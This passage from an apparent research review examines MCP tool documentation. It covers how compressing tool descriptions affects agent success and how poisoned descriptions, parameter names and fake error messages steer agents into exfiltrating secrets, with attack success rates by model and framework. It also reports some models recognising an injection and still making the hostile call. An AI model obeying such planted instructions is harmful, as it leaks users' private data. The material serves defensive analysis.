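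The best set of components may also depend on the model. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one field at a time in the documentation of 26 office tools, removing it if present and adding it if missing. A single change raised or lowered the success rate by an average of 6.34 points. For 12 of the 17 fields, the direction of the effect differed between GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the average ignores sign and would be above zero even if the changes had no effect. In one of the more consistent results, adding the conditions under which a tool may be called raised GPT-4o's success rate in data analysis, email and calendar tasks, by 0.75 to 11.25 points.

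### One sentence can decide the outcome

The useful part of a component may be a single sentence, so choosing which whole components to cut is a crude way to shorten a description. To explain why guidelines helped so much in finance, Hasan and colleagues point to the tool `get_historical_stock_prices`. Its guidelines advised the agent to choose a range that includes trading days and to "set end_date one day later than expected". To get the price for 2 December, the agent has to set the end date to 3 December. When the researchers used the same date for the start and end, the tool returned nothing. An agent that asked for a month without knowing the rule would probably get a plausible list with the last day missing.

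The limitations component for the same tool contained a much less useful sentence, "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", which mentions a problem but not how to handle it. Hasan and colleagues suggest that text like this cancelled some of the benefit of the guidelines. That is a reasonable guess, but they based it on reading the descriptions and did not test the agent with and without each sentence.

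Huang (2026) tested a shortened description in *SPRING-5*, using models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The description of the order-lookup tool in a well-known retail benchmark includes a warning that order numbers begin with "#". Huang deleted that warning and its example and changed nothing else. The agent's cost rose from the ideal level to 17.4 times that level.

This cost index divides the calls an agent makes by the number a perfect solver would need, and it charges 25 calls for every wrong answer. It is therefore mostly a measure of failure. If each task needed one call, and the agent made one call whenever it succeeded, an index of 17.4 would mean a share of wrong answers w such that

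(1 − w) × 1 + w × 25 = 17.4

which gives w ≈ 0.68, or about two thirds of the tasks. The result is far too large to be noise. When Huang evaluated identical text twice, the two cost figures usually differed by a factor of no more than about 1.6.

Other rules turned out to be unnecessary. In an early trial, Huang left out the rules that a query must include a date range and that the range's start and end must be given together. The agent followed the ideal path anyway, because many interfaces work that way. A sentence in a description is therefore more useful when the model is less likely to guess its content. For the rainfall tool from the first section, a model would probably guess that dates take the form YYYY-MM-DD, but it has no reason to guess that the result omits days without a reading.

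What counts as surprising also changes as models improve. Huang built 20 tools, each with one important fact left out of its documentation, and the stronger of the two models tested could handle four of them without help. Over 2,644 sessions, 54% of the wrong answers came without a rejected call, a refusal or a retry. Huang chose unusual rules that fail silently, so these figures overstate the danger of shortening a typical description. They still show that an operator who shortens a description and then looks only for error messages will miss many failures.

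### Rewriting in fewer words

Early evidence for shortening tool documentation looked strong. In *EASYTOOL*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rewrite the documentation in two stages. ChatGPT first reduced it to a short statement of what the tool and each of its functions do. It then listed the parameters and wrote a scenario with sample values, and the researchers ran these samples to check that they worked. The average documentation in the ToolBench benchmark shrank from 2,530 tokens to 748.

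On 300 difficult requests from that benchmark, ChatGPT's average success rate rose from 15.0% to 52.8% and GPT-4's from 46.0% to 70.0%, as judged by GPT-4. Mistral-7B, a small open model, went from zero to 47.0%, which suggests that it could not work with the original format at all. Besides shortening the text, the rewrite removed web addresses and identifiers, put every tool into the same layout, and added a tested example. Yuan and colleagues' main results don't separate the effects of these changes, so it's unclear whether brevity caused the gains.

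EASYTOOL has done less well against better baselines. Huang cites a 2026 comparison in which its descriptions performed worse than the originals on single-step tasks. In Huang's own benchmark, a version of the method closed only 1% of the gap between faulty and ideal documentation. The rewriter in that test had only the declared schema, so it could not supply a rule that the schema omitted.

Gao, Li and colleagues tested shortening on a much larger scale in *SkillReducer* (2026), though on a related kind of text. Their system compresses *skills*, which are instruction files that coding agents such as Claude Code load when a task calls for them. Each skill has a longer body and a short description, which the agent uses to decide whether to load the skill, much as it would use a tool description to choose between tools.

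The system removed clauses from each description for as long as a language model could still pick the right skill from six candidates, then tested the shortened descriptions in Claude Code. Of the 536 skills that worked there with their uncompressed description, 252 still worked with the shortened one, 245 needed some of the deleted text back, and 39 needed all of it. More than half of the cuts that passed the simulated six-candidate test therefore failed in the real agent. For most of these skills, the uncompressed description was machine-written because the skill's author had provided little or none.

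Skill bodies were easier to shorten. Gao and colleagues sorted the content of 600 skills into rules, background, examples and templates. They condensed the rules and moved the rest into separate files that the agent could open. The text that the agent always receives shrank by 39% on average, and the mean task score rose slightly, from 0.722 to 0.742. Scores rose for a quarter of the skills and fell for 14%.

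This test favours compression, because the system restored text to the skill whenever an evaluation task failed without it, then used the same tasks for the final score. On a subset of 50 skills, compression lowered the score slightly, from 0.921 to 0.909. The results are better evidence that careful cutting does no measurable harm than that it helps.

### Compressing the schema itself

The prose is only part of what a tool costs in tokens. The JSON in which servers send their schemas is full of brackets, quotation marks and repeated labels. Sakizli (2026), in *TSCG*, presents a program that converts these schemas into compact text by fixed rules, without using a model. One example in the paper shrinks a file-search tool from about 120 tokens to 45:

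```
search_files(query:str path?:str)
|Search files by content or pattern
```

The question mark shows that `path` is optional. The conversion also dropped the notes describing `query` as a search string and `path` as a directory to search in. A model could guess both meanings, so the loss is probably harmless here. But the example shows that a program meant to preserve meaning can still delete documentation.

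Sakizli compared three ways of presenting the same tools: the provider's function-calling interface, the full JSON schema as plain text, and the compressed text. The accuracy score gives 60% of its weight to choosing the right tool and 40% to filling in the parameters. It doesn't measure whether an agent completes a task.

| Model and number of tools | Provider's interface | Full JSON as text | Compressed text |
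|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 16 tools | 74.0 | 51.1 | 85.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 43 tools | 90.0 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o, 16 tools | 55.5 | 45.7 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, 43 tools | 70.0 | 55.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.2, 16 tools | 51.9 | 78.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.2, 43 tools | 82.4 | 98.2 | 91.6 |

Compressed text beat the provider's interface in every row, but the reasons differ by model. Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came from moving the full JSON into plain text, before any compression. Compressing that text then lowered its score by 6.6 points with 43 tools. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did badly with JSON as text, but compression more than made up for that. GPT-4o's compressed text was only 6% shorter than the version in OpenAI's interface, so brevity can hardly explain its gain of 9.7 points with 43 tools.

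The same distinction explains the paper's most striking result, in which Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, went from 0% to 84.4% with 20 tools. When Sakizli separated the two effects, the change of format added 92 points on average and the compression removed 7. Of the six small models in that analysis, four lost between 7 and 23 points to compression and two hardly changed.

None of the differences for the large models is firmly established. Sakizli ran 107 significance tests, and nine results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, all for two small models that had done badly with JSON. An operator could still reasonably try a plainer format, because it may improve accuracy without removing any information.

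### Why shorter text sometimes helps

Shortening tool descriptions clearly helps when the full text does not fit in the context window. *Tool-Schema Compression Enables Agentic RAG Under Constrained Context Budgets* (Sakizli, 2026) tested agents that needed room for both their tools and retrieved documents. The schemas of 28 tools took up about 11,000 tokens, which is more than an 8,192-token context window can hold. With that window, eight models answered an average of 2.6% of the questions correctly using the full schemas, and 23.1% after compression halved the schemas. With a 32,768-token window, compression changed the scores of four out of five models by no more than one point.

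In the intermediate case, a window of 16,384 tokens, both the full and compressed versions fitted. Compression made room for about three times as many retrieved passages, but the median change across 14 models was a loss of one point. An operator with a few dozen tools and a current model with a large window should therefore expect compression to lower bills but not improve answers.

Shortening a description can also help by removing wrong or confusing text, such as the vague limitation in the stock-price tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) provides some support for this. In 1,000 queries across ten MCP servers, accurate descriptions had an effect of +8.8% on tool selection, compared with +5.9% for complete ones. This suggests that operators should worry about false statements in a description at least as much as about gaps. However, these figures measure how often a model picks the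 tool, not whether it then finishes the task.

Gao and colleagues propose a third reason, which is that irrelevant material distracts the model from the rules. Their data fit this explanation. The mean score rose most, from 0.743 to 0.831, for skills from a curated marketplace, which average almost 6,000 tokens. Community skills are about a quarter as long and gained very little. Few tool descriptions are anywhere near 6,000 tokens, so operators who shorten them should expect less benefit from reduced distraction than skill authors would.

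### Which cuts did the damage?

Gao and colleagues also compared several ways of cutting the same 50 skills to the same number of tokens. This comparison is the best available evidence on how the method matters.

| Method | Mean task score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 0.921 |
| Sorting by content, then condensing | 0.909 |
| A language model told to shorten the text | 0.866 |
| Truncation | 0.791 |
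| Deleting words that a model finds predictable | 0.767 |
| Deleting sentences at random | 0.694 |

For descriptions shortened to the same length, the drop in score ranged from almost nothing to more than 0.2, depending on the method. Truncation, which an operator might apply as an automatic limit of, say, 120 characters per description, was one of the worst methods on this list, even though it keeps the beginning of the text, where descriptions often state the tool's purpose. Deleting predictable words did even worse, perhaps because a word can be easy to predict and still be essential to a rule.

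Removing repetition was the safest cut. When Gao and colleagues deleted only the passages in a skill's reference files that duplicated its body, the score was 0.944, compared with 0.939 for the original. Removing filler such as polite phrases and hedges was nearly as safe in Sakizli's tests. Qwen3 14B lost an average of 6.6 points under full compression, but its accuracy rose by 4.4 points when only filler was removed.

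Examples are harder to classify. Hasan and colleagues found no significant loss in performance without them, and the guidelines and limitations in their enriched text often stated what an example would have shown. However, Gao and colleagues report that the most common genuine failure after compression involved an example that was the only statement of a rule. For instance, a sample date may be the only indication of the required format. An operator can safely delete such an example only after stating the rule elsewhere, such as in a schema constraint.

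Removing all the descriptions appears to do the most harm when a task needs several tools. Sakizli tested function signatures alone, which are close to a bare schema. With 16 tools, signatures alone scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for compressed text with descriptions. With 50 tools of similar purpose, the scores were 98.5% and 100%. Sakizli attributes the gap with 50 tools to requests that need several tools in sequence, which scored 75.0% without descriptions and 87.5% with them. This is weak evidence because the 87.5% is inconsistent with the overall score of 100%, but ToolTalk also showed a larger loss on its harder conversations.

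## How much injection risk enters through tool descriptions?

The protection gained by cutting tool documentation depends on how often poisoned text works. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026) reports that attacks on agents built on 18 models succeeded in 22.9% of attempts. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.4% to 49.7%, so the risk depends heavily on which model an agent uses.

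### What counted as a successful attack

Shaikh and Montaruli tested every combination of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 agent frameworks (software libraries that connect a model to its tools), for a total of 9,720 runs. One of the 12 frameworks was OpenAI's plain programming interface, included as a baseline. In each run, the agent had access to an honest MCP server, with five tools for handling files and making web requests, and a hostile one, whose tools carried the attacker's text. The researchers planted a secret in a file, gave the agent a harmless task, and checked whether it tried to send the secret to a decoy web server.

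Two automatic checks decided the result. One searched the tool calls that the agent issued for the decoy's address or the secret. The other searched the decoy's own log for requests that arrived during the run. An attack counted as successful if either check found something, which happened in 2,113 runs. The evidence in those runs varied in strength:

| Evidence | Runs | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
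| The decoy received the secret | 255 | 12.1% |
| The decoy received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent issued a hostile call, but nothing reached the decoy | 1,371 | 64.9% |

Earlier benchmarks mostly recorded whether a model wrote a hostile call, without running it. The attack success rate here would be 2.8% if only runs in which the secret arrived were counted, and 8.1% if every request that reached the decoy were counted.

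Both figures are probably too low. In 1,067 of the 1,371 weaker cases, the agent called a tool on the hostile server that the researchers had built to record the call and pass nothing on. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained. In another 290 cases, the agent only read a planted file. The agent contacted the attacker in some way in 19.6% of runs, not counting those reads and 14 calls to forbidden tools.

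The results are stable. Repeating the full experiment produced an overall rate within 0.1 points of the first and the same verdict in 93.5% of individual runs. The researchers also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand. However, they did not measure how well the agents completed the same tasks without poisoned text, so a model that rarely manages to call a tool would look resistant.

### Differences between models

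| Developer | Attack success rate by model (%) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4; Opus 4.8: 1.5; Sonnet 5: 1.9; Haiku 4.5: 12.5; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5 |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6; V3.2: 44.0 |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1 |
| Mistral | Large 2: 21.6; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3; Large 3: 43.7 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1 |
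| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8 |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. It also limits how much an operator can gain by withholding text, because doing so can't prevent more attacks than were already succeeding. Withholding text could lower the attack success rate by at most about 50 percentage points for an agent running Nova Pro, and by less than half a point for one running Fable 5, at least against attacks like these.

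Shaikh and Montaruli took most of their scenarios from published techniques, and they note that a model may do well partly because its developer trained it on similar attacks. An attacker who writes new text for a particular model could succeed more often. Fable 5's rate also leaves out 68 runs in which the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced anything, so those attacks failed without testing the model.

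Models that resisted did so in different ways. Opus 4.8 refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description as the reason. Sonnet 4.5 refused in only 17 of the 453 runs in which the attack failed, and usually carried on with the task instead. In four of the ten runs where the attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but made the hostile call anyway. An operator therefore can't treat a warning in the agent's output as proof that the attack failed.

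### Differences between frameworks and products

Nine of the 12 frameworks had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the differences among them were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.91). The researchers read the code of all the frameworks and found that none checks a tool description before passing it to the model.

Two of the other three frameworks had lower rates for reasons unrelated to the content of descriptions. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, refuses to load two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the hostile server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so 250 attacks failed before the model saw anything. Without those runs, Pydantic AI's rate would be 25.0%, in line with the nine frameworks. AG2's rate was 4.6%, mainly because the part that runs tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request. The model still generated the call for that request, so Shaikh and Montaruli warn against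 treating AG2 as a secure choice.

Smolagents was the exception in the other direction, at 34.4%. Most frameworks give the model a structured list of tools. Smolagents presents each tool as a Python object with a docstring, a note in the code explaining what a function does, and the model responds by writing code. Shaikh and Montaruli think that models learned to resist injection in structured tool definitions and that this training carries over poorly to code, but they did not test that explanation. The compact text formats in the previous section also change how tools are presented to the model, so adopting one to save tokens may change the injection risk too.

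Frameworks with similar averages can also differ for a particular model. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine typical frameworks, compared with 10.2 points for the median model. An operator therefore has to test a specific combination of model and framework to know its risk.

Finished products differ more than frameworks do in how vulnerable they are to poisoned tools. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested four poisoned tools on seven agent applications in November 2025. The attacks aimed to read private files, record the user's activity, show a phishing link, and run a script from the internet. Of the 28 attempts, five succeeded fully, seven succeeded in part and 16 failed. Four of the five full successes were against Cursor, the coding agent in Invariant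 Labs' demonstrations.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their experiment can't separate the two. Cursor ran with its default mix of models, while several of the safer applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers attribute some of the failed attacks to refusals by that model. There is some evidence that the application matters. With Sonnet 4.5 in both, Claude Desktop blocked the attempt to read private files, while Claude Code only partly blocked it. However, with only one verdict per combination, this difference could be chance.

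### Differences between attacks

Shaikh and Montaruli sorted the scenarios into 14 classes. The table shows seven of them.

| Class | Channel or aim | Successes / runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding | The values that the agent puts into a call | 108 / 208 | 51.9% |
| Description poisoning | The tool description | 1,460 / 5,359 | 27.2% |
| Confused deputy | A tool result that leads the agent to misuse an honest tool | 161 / 627 | 25.7% |
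| Annotation injection | The annotations field | 50 / 206 | 24.3% |
| Memory poisoning | Text meant to persist in the agent's memory | 118 / 1,025 | 11.5% |
| Authority spoofing | A false claim of authority | 7 / 210 | 3.3% |
| Invisible encoding | Characters that display as nothing | 0 / 209 | 0.0% |

Parameter binding has the highest rate, but each scenario produced at most 216 runs, so its 208 runs must come from a single scenario. Most of the other classes, including invisible encoding, also come from a single scenario each. These rates show how one attack fared against many agents, and a different attack of the same class could do much better or worse. The 27.2% for description poisoning is an average over very different attacks, one family of which reached 66.0%.

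Injection risk also enters through tool annotations. Hostile text in that field worked almost as often as hostile text in a description. Under the MCP specification, clients should already treat annotations from unknown servers as untrusted.

The overall rate of 22.9% depends heavily on which attacks the researchers included. Of the 45 scenarios, 26 target the description, because every framework exposes that field and earlier research had concentrated on it. These scenarios make up 58% of the runs that produced a verdict and 69% of the successes. Weighting all 14 classes equally would give a rate of 17.8%. Neither number estimates how often real agents are successfully attacked, because nobody knows how often real attackers use each method or attack at all.

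Four scenarios have class names that suggest other channels, such as streaming and notifications, but their attacks consist of descriptions that only mention those channels. At least 30 of the 45 scenarios therefore seem to rely on text in a description, so the experiment provides better evidence about descriptions than about other channels.

### Do more capable models fall for it more often?

An earlier benchmark, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), suggested that they do. The researchers took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total and added a poisoned tool to each server's list. They wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models and ran them on 20 agent settings, counting some models twice, with and without reasoning. An attack counted as successful if the model responded to a harmless request by calling a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The researchers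 recorded the call but did not check whether it caused harm.

The average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely refused outright; Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues didn't count this as a success because such a call is easier to notice, but the description had still changed what the agent did.

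The most effective attacks changed a parameter, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which tool the agent chose. They succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average, compared with 26.7% and 36.7% for the two types that diverted the agent to a different tool. This fits the high rate for parameter binding in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment. In both experiments the agent appears to be doing what the user asked, so there is little to alert the model or a person glancing at the tool's name.

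The best evidence on capability comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off:

| Qwen3 model | Attack success without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0 | 41.8 |
| 14B | 5.1 | 27.1 |
| 32B | 23.7 | 58.5 |
| 235B | 17.2 | 50.6 |

Reasoning raised the rate by at least 22 points at every size. The effect of size is much less clear, since the 14B model did better than the 8B model and the 235B model did better than the 32B one. Wang and colleagues think that capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. It is also possible that weaker models overlook the hostile instruction or can't figure out how to carry it out.

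This does not hold as a general rule among newer models. Anthropic's three newest models in the 2026 experiment had rates below 2%, while its two older ones were above 12%. But Mistral's Large 3, which is newer and bigger than Large 2, had a rate twice as high. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that the effort a developer puts into safety training matters more than a model's size or release date. That seems likely, although they did not measure this effort directly. The pattern in MCPTox may occur when a developer improves a model's ability to follow instructions without also teaching it which instructions to distrust.

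Measured injection rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1, which appears in both experiments, followed the poisoned text in 70.9% of cases in MCPTox but in 3.6% of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs. In the later experiment, its rate was the same in all nine typical frameworks, and Gemma 3's rate didn't vary across them either. This may be because the two models rarely managed to issue a tool call through those frameworks, in which case their low rates would be weak evidence that they resist injection.

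Poisoned text in a tool description can work even if the agent never calls that tool. Invariant Labs showed this in its email demonstration, and *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed it in 12 agent settings.

### Descriptions compared with tool results

An attacker can instead put instructions in the results that tools return, which the agent also reads. Removing tool descriptions does not block this route. The available comparisons suggest that tool results are at least as dangerous as descriptions.

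*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. Li and Gao attacked ten combinations of four applications and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of three attack goals, they put the hostile text either in a tool's description or in a false error message that the tool returned. The table shows average success rates, calculated from their results for the ten combinations.

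| Aim | Through the description (%) | Through an error message (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse the application's built-in tools | 84 | 96 |
| Extract the system prompt, tool list or chat history | 82 | 94 |
| Misuse tools from MCP servers | 60 | 74 |

Injections through error messages succeeded more often than injections through tool descriptions for all three aims. Most of the difference came from GPT-4o, whose average rate of following the injected instructions rose from 40% to 69%. The other two models already followed the description about 90% of the time, so their rates had little room to rise. Every rate in the study is a multiple of 20%, which suggests only five attempts per setting, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably resist injections through both channels better. Much like Sonnet 5 a year later, Gemini 2.5 Pro often noticed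 that the instructions were abnormal and followed them anyway.

In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded in 27.2% of runs, while confused-deputy attacks, which arrived through tool results, succeeded in 25.7%. Judging by the number of runs, there were only three confused-deputy scenarios, against 26 for descriptions, so a different selection of attacks could easily change how the two compare.

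Injection through tool descriptions works far better when the attack is written for that channel. MCPTox tested attacks written specifically for descriptions, and on Qwen3 8B they succeeded in 41.8% of cases with reasoning and 14.0% without it. It also tested attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of injection through tool results, by moving their text into descriptions. These succeeded in 0.1% of cases with reasoning and none without it. A command in a tool result is the newest text in the context and arrives while the agent is deciding what to do next. In a description, the same command is one entry in a long list that the model read before it started. The low rates for the InjecAgent attacks therefore mainly reflect text written for a different channel, rather than a low risk from descriptions.

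Only a server's developer, or someone who has taken over the server, can poison its tool descriptions, but tool results often contain text from many other people. Anyone who can email the user can get text into the context of an agent that reads the inbox, even if the email tool and its description are trustworthy. However, the agent sees a hostile result only if it calls a tool that returns it, whereas a hostile description is in its context from the start. Li and Gao's false error messages came from the hostile server, so the attack could begin only after the agent called the attacker's tool.

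Tool descriptions are a greater concern when an agent connects to unknown servers but reads little outside content. When an agent reads web pages and email through a few well-known servers, most of the injection risk probably comes from tool results.

### How common are poisoned descriptions?

Estimates for public servers range from less than 0.1% to more than 11%, mainly because researchers counted different things. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) notes that large-scale measurements are newer and less common than studies of the attacks.

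The lowest figure comes from Li and Gao, who collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in mid-2025. They extracted as many tools as they could from four of the registries and searched the descriptions for suspicious phrases and attention-grabbing labels, which flagged 18 servers. After reading the descriptions, they found that most of these servers were demonstrations of the attack, including a deliberately vulnerable one for teaching. Five others contained ordinary instructions to use another tool. These instructions could confuse an agent but were apparently not malicious.

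A search for phrases will miss well-written attacks. In MCPTox, adding a conspicuous command to override other instructions raised the average success rate by less than three points, so an attacker loses little by leaving it out. Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern scanner missed 25 of their 45 scenarios. Li and Gao's collection could therefore contain well over 18 poisoned servers, but their data can't show how many more.

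The higher figures probably include many false alarms. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 scan, also by a team led by Hasan, that reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers on the public internet in July 2026 and flagged 47 (11.4%) for tool poisoning. Padilla's category includes servers whose tool definitions changed between two requests without notice, which could be an attack or just a software update. The flags are automatic, and Padilla had not yet measured how many were correct. The three vulnerabilities that Padilla describes in detail are flaws in how servers handle input, not hostile tool descriptions.

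Both surveys also leave out a lot. Padilla could reach only servers on the public internet, but many operators run servers on their own machines. The population also changes quickly. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed were live on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later, so a list of safe servers would soon be out of date.

Attackers also have easier ways to abuse an installed server. mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026* lists the September 2025 postmark-mcp backdoor as a supply-chain attack, separately from tool poisoning. In such attacks, the harm comes from the server's code, so what the model reads about the tool makes no difference.

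The rarity of poisoned descriptions in registries is some comfort to an operator choosing a server, but much less to one who has already installed a bad one. A hostile web page affects the run in which the agent reads it. A poisoned description is in the context every time the agent runs. Suppose that an attack succeeds in 25% of tasks, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten tasks is then

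1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

With Fable 5's rate of 0.4%, the same calculation gives about 4%. Both figures are probably too high, because outcomes are not independent and an agent that resists an attack once will often resist it again. But a low attack success rate per task can still be a problem for an agent that runs all day.

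## Does removing the prose remove the risk?

Deleting tool documentation blocks attacks that depend on it, but an attacker can still use tool names, error messages and tool results. No published experiment seems to have stripped or truncated tool descriptions as a defence and measured both attack success and task success. The most relevant evidence suggests that a bare schema would stop most attacks written for descriptions but would be much less effective against an attacker who adapts.

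### Experiments that hide whole tools

The closest tests involve a *tool filter*, which hides entire tools from the agent, not just their prose. As *ToolFence* (2026) describes the procedure, a model first reads the user's task and the complete list of tools, then names the tools the task needs. The software discards any name that isn't on the list and starts a new conversation in which the agent sees only the chosen tools.

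*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared this filter with two other defences, using three models and the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. One defence repeats the user's request after each tool call. The other, spotlighting, adds markers to separate instructions from other text.

| Defence | Attack success through tool definitions (%) | Attack success through tool results (%) |
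|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 18.1 |
| Repeating the request | 54.6 | 10.4 |
| Spotlighting | 53.9 | 17.4 |
| Tool filter | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The filter stopped every attack, but task success fell from 64.6% to 27.1%. Stripping only the prose should lower task success less, because the agent keeps all its tools, but it should also give less protection. The filter probably stopped attacks delivered through tool results by hiding the tools those attacks needed, and a bare schema leaves those tools available.

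Results from other tests of tool filters differ on both task success and attack success. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), which used 76 tasks, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time with a filter in place. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of the tasks with the filter and 67.1% with no defence. A filter therefore doesn't have to cause a large loss in task success.

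Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a worse result for security in *Think Twice Before You Act*. They chose about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo, all rarely used by agents, and poisoned their descriptions with text telling GPT-4o to call a more sensitive tool first. Five existing defences, including a tool filter, reduced these attacks but did not stop them. One possible reason is that the filtering model has to read the poisoned descriptions to choose tools. A host that deletes prose by a fixed rule avoids this problem because no model reads the deleted text.

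### What each cut leaves open

The table shows which text from a server still reaches the model after three kinds of cut, assuming the host copies everything else unchanged.

| Text written by the server's developer | Description cut at 120 characters | Description deleted | Bare schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Partly open | Closed | Closed |
| Parameter notes | Open | Open | Closed |
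| Allowed and default values | Open | Open | Closed |
| Annotations and output notes, if the host shows them | Open | Open | Closed |
| Tool and parameter names | Open | Open | Open |
| Error messages and other tool results | Open | Open | Open |

Deleting only the descriptions leaves the parameter notes, which are a natural place to hide an instruction. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) includes an attack in a parameter note that evaded a keyword filter because it read like configuration guidance. Shaikh and Montaruli think models are less likely to act on text that appears only in schema fields, but they do not report a separate success rate for parameter notes.

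In several of the experiments described earlier, deleting parameter notes hurt performance more than deleting tool descriptions did. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found that 77% of parameter notes contained operational constraints, such as requirements for the input. An operator who keeps the notes to preserve performance gives up part of the protection against prompt injection.

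Checking that a schema is correctly formed does little to help, because a hostile note is still valid text. In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025), schema validation alone lowered the rate of unsafe tool calls from 0.36 to 0.34.

### Poisoning the rest of the schema

Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, showed that instructions can work from other parts of a tool's definition. Kosman, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, modified a server and tried four placements on the coding agent Cursor:

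- In a parameter's type, the attack failed because Cursor rejected the schema as invalid.
- In the list of required parameters, it partly succeeded. The model tried to follow the instruction, but Cursor rejected the resulting call.
- In an extra field that the tool's code did not define, it succeeded.
- In a parameter's name, it succeeded, although the tool description was harmless.

These are single demonstrations on one product, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. A host can block the first three by building its own schema from the parameter names and a fixed set of recognised types. The fourth still works if the host keeps the server's parameter names, whatever else it removes. In that attack, a parameter's name described the contents of a private file, and the agent supplied them. With a bare schema, a model has to work out from a parameter's name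 what to supply, so it has little basis for treating such a request as odd.

The rules for tool names stop only crude attacks. One of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios put a line break and a hidden comment in a tool's name. The model provider's interface rejected the name in seven frameworks, and another framework, AG2, rejected it through its own check. But an instruction written in ordinary words joined by underscores would satisfy the character rules, and the recommended 128-character limit leaves room for a sentence.

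Allowed values can replace some of the prose in parameter notes, as the rewritten rainfall tool showed, but they pose a similar problem because the server's developer writes them too. Kosman recommends scanning allowed and default values for instructions, though the published trials included neither kind of value. An operator who wants to keep these values can write them in-house, or accept only short ones that use a limited set of characters.

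A server can influence the model through more than its tools. Zhao and colleagues point out that MCP servers can also offer data resources and prompt templates, each with its own name and description. Some hosts also show the model the server's name. In one of the paper's examples, a malicious server puts "official" in its name, and the model may trust it over PayPal's real server. Stripping tool descriptions could make this worse by removing text that would help the model tell the two apart.

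### Error messages and tool results

Kosman also built a calculator tool whose description was harmless but whose output was a false error message saying that the calculation needed the contents of a private login key. The agent read the key with a different tool and sent it to the calculator in a second call, and the calculator then returned the correct sum. In another version, the hostile message came from a web service behind the tool, so the tool's own code was clean as well. Both attacks arrive through the tool's output, so cutting the documentation doesn't affect them.

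Stripping the documentation might even increase an agent's exposure to this channel. Agents without documentation make more failed calls, as the GeoGebra experiment showed, so they read more error messages. The effect on risk may be small, though, because a hostile server can return a false error even when the agent's call is correct.

A poisoned tool description can influence an agent that never calls the hostile server, whereas a false error message reaches the agent only after a call. With descriptions removed, the server has little besides the names in its schema to influence an agent that has no reason to call it. This may be the main security benefit of removing descriptions for an operator who connects many servers and rarely uses most of them.

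### Why a length limit is weak

Truncation is the easiest cut to automate, but it offers little protection. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checks tool descriptions when a server connects, and ran it on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten public servers.

| Check | Scenarios flagged, of 45 | Benign descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 | 6 |
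| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

The length check flagged two scenarios, both of which the instruction check had already flagged. In the other 43, no description was longer than 500 characters, so truncating at that length would have left the attack intact.

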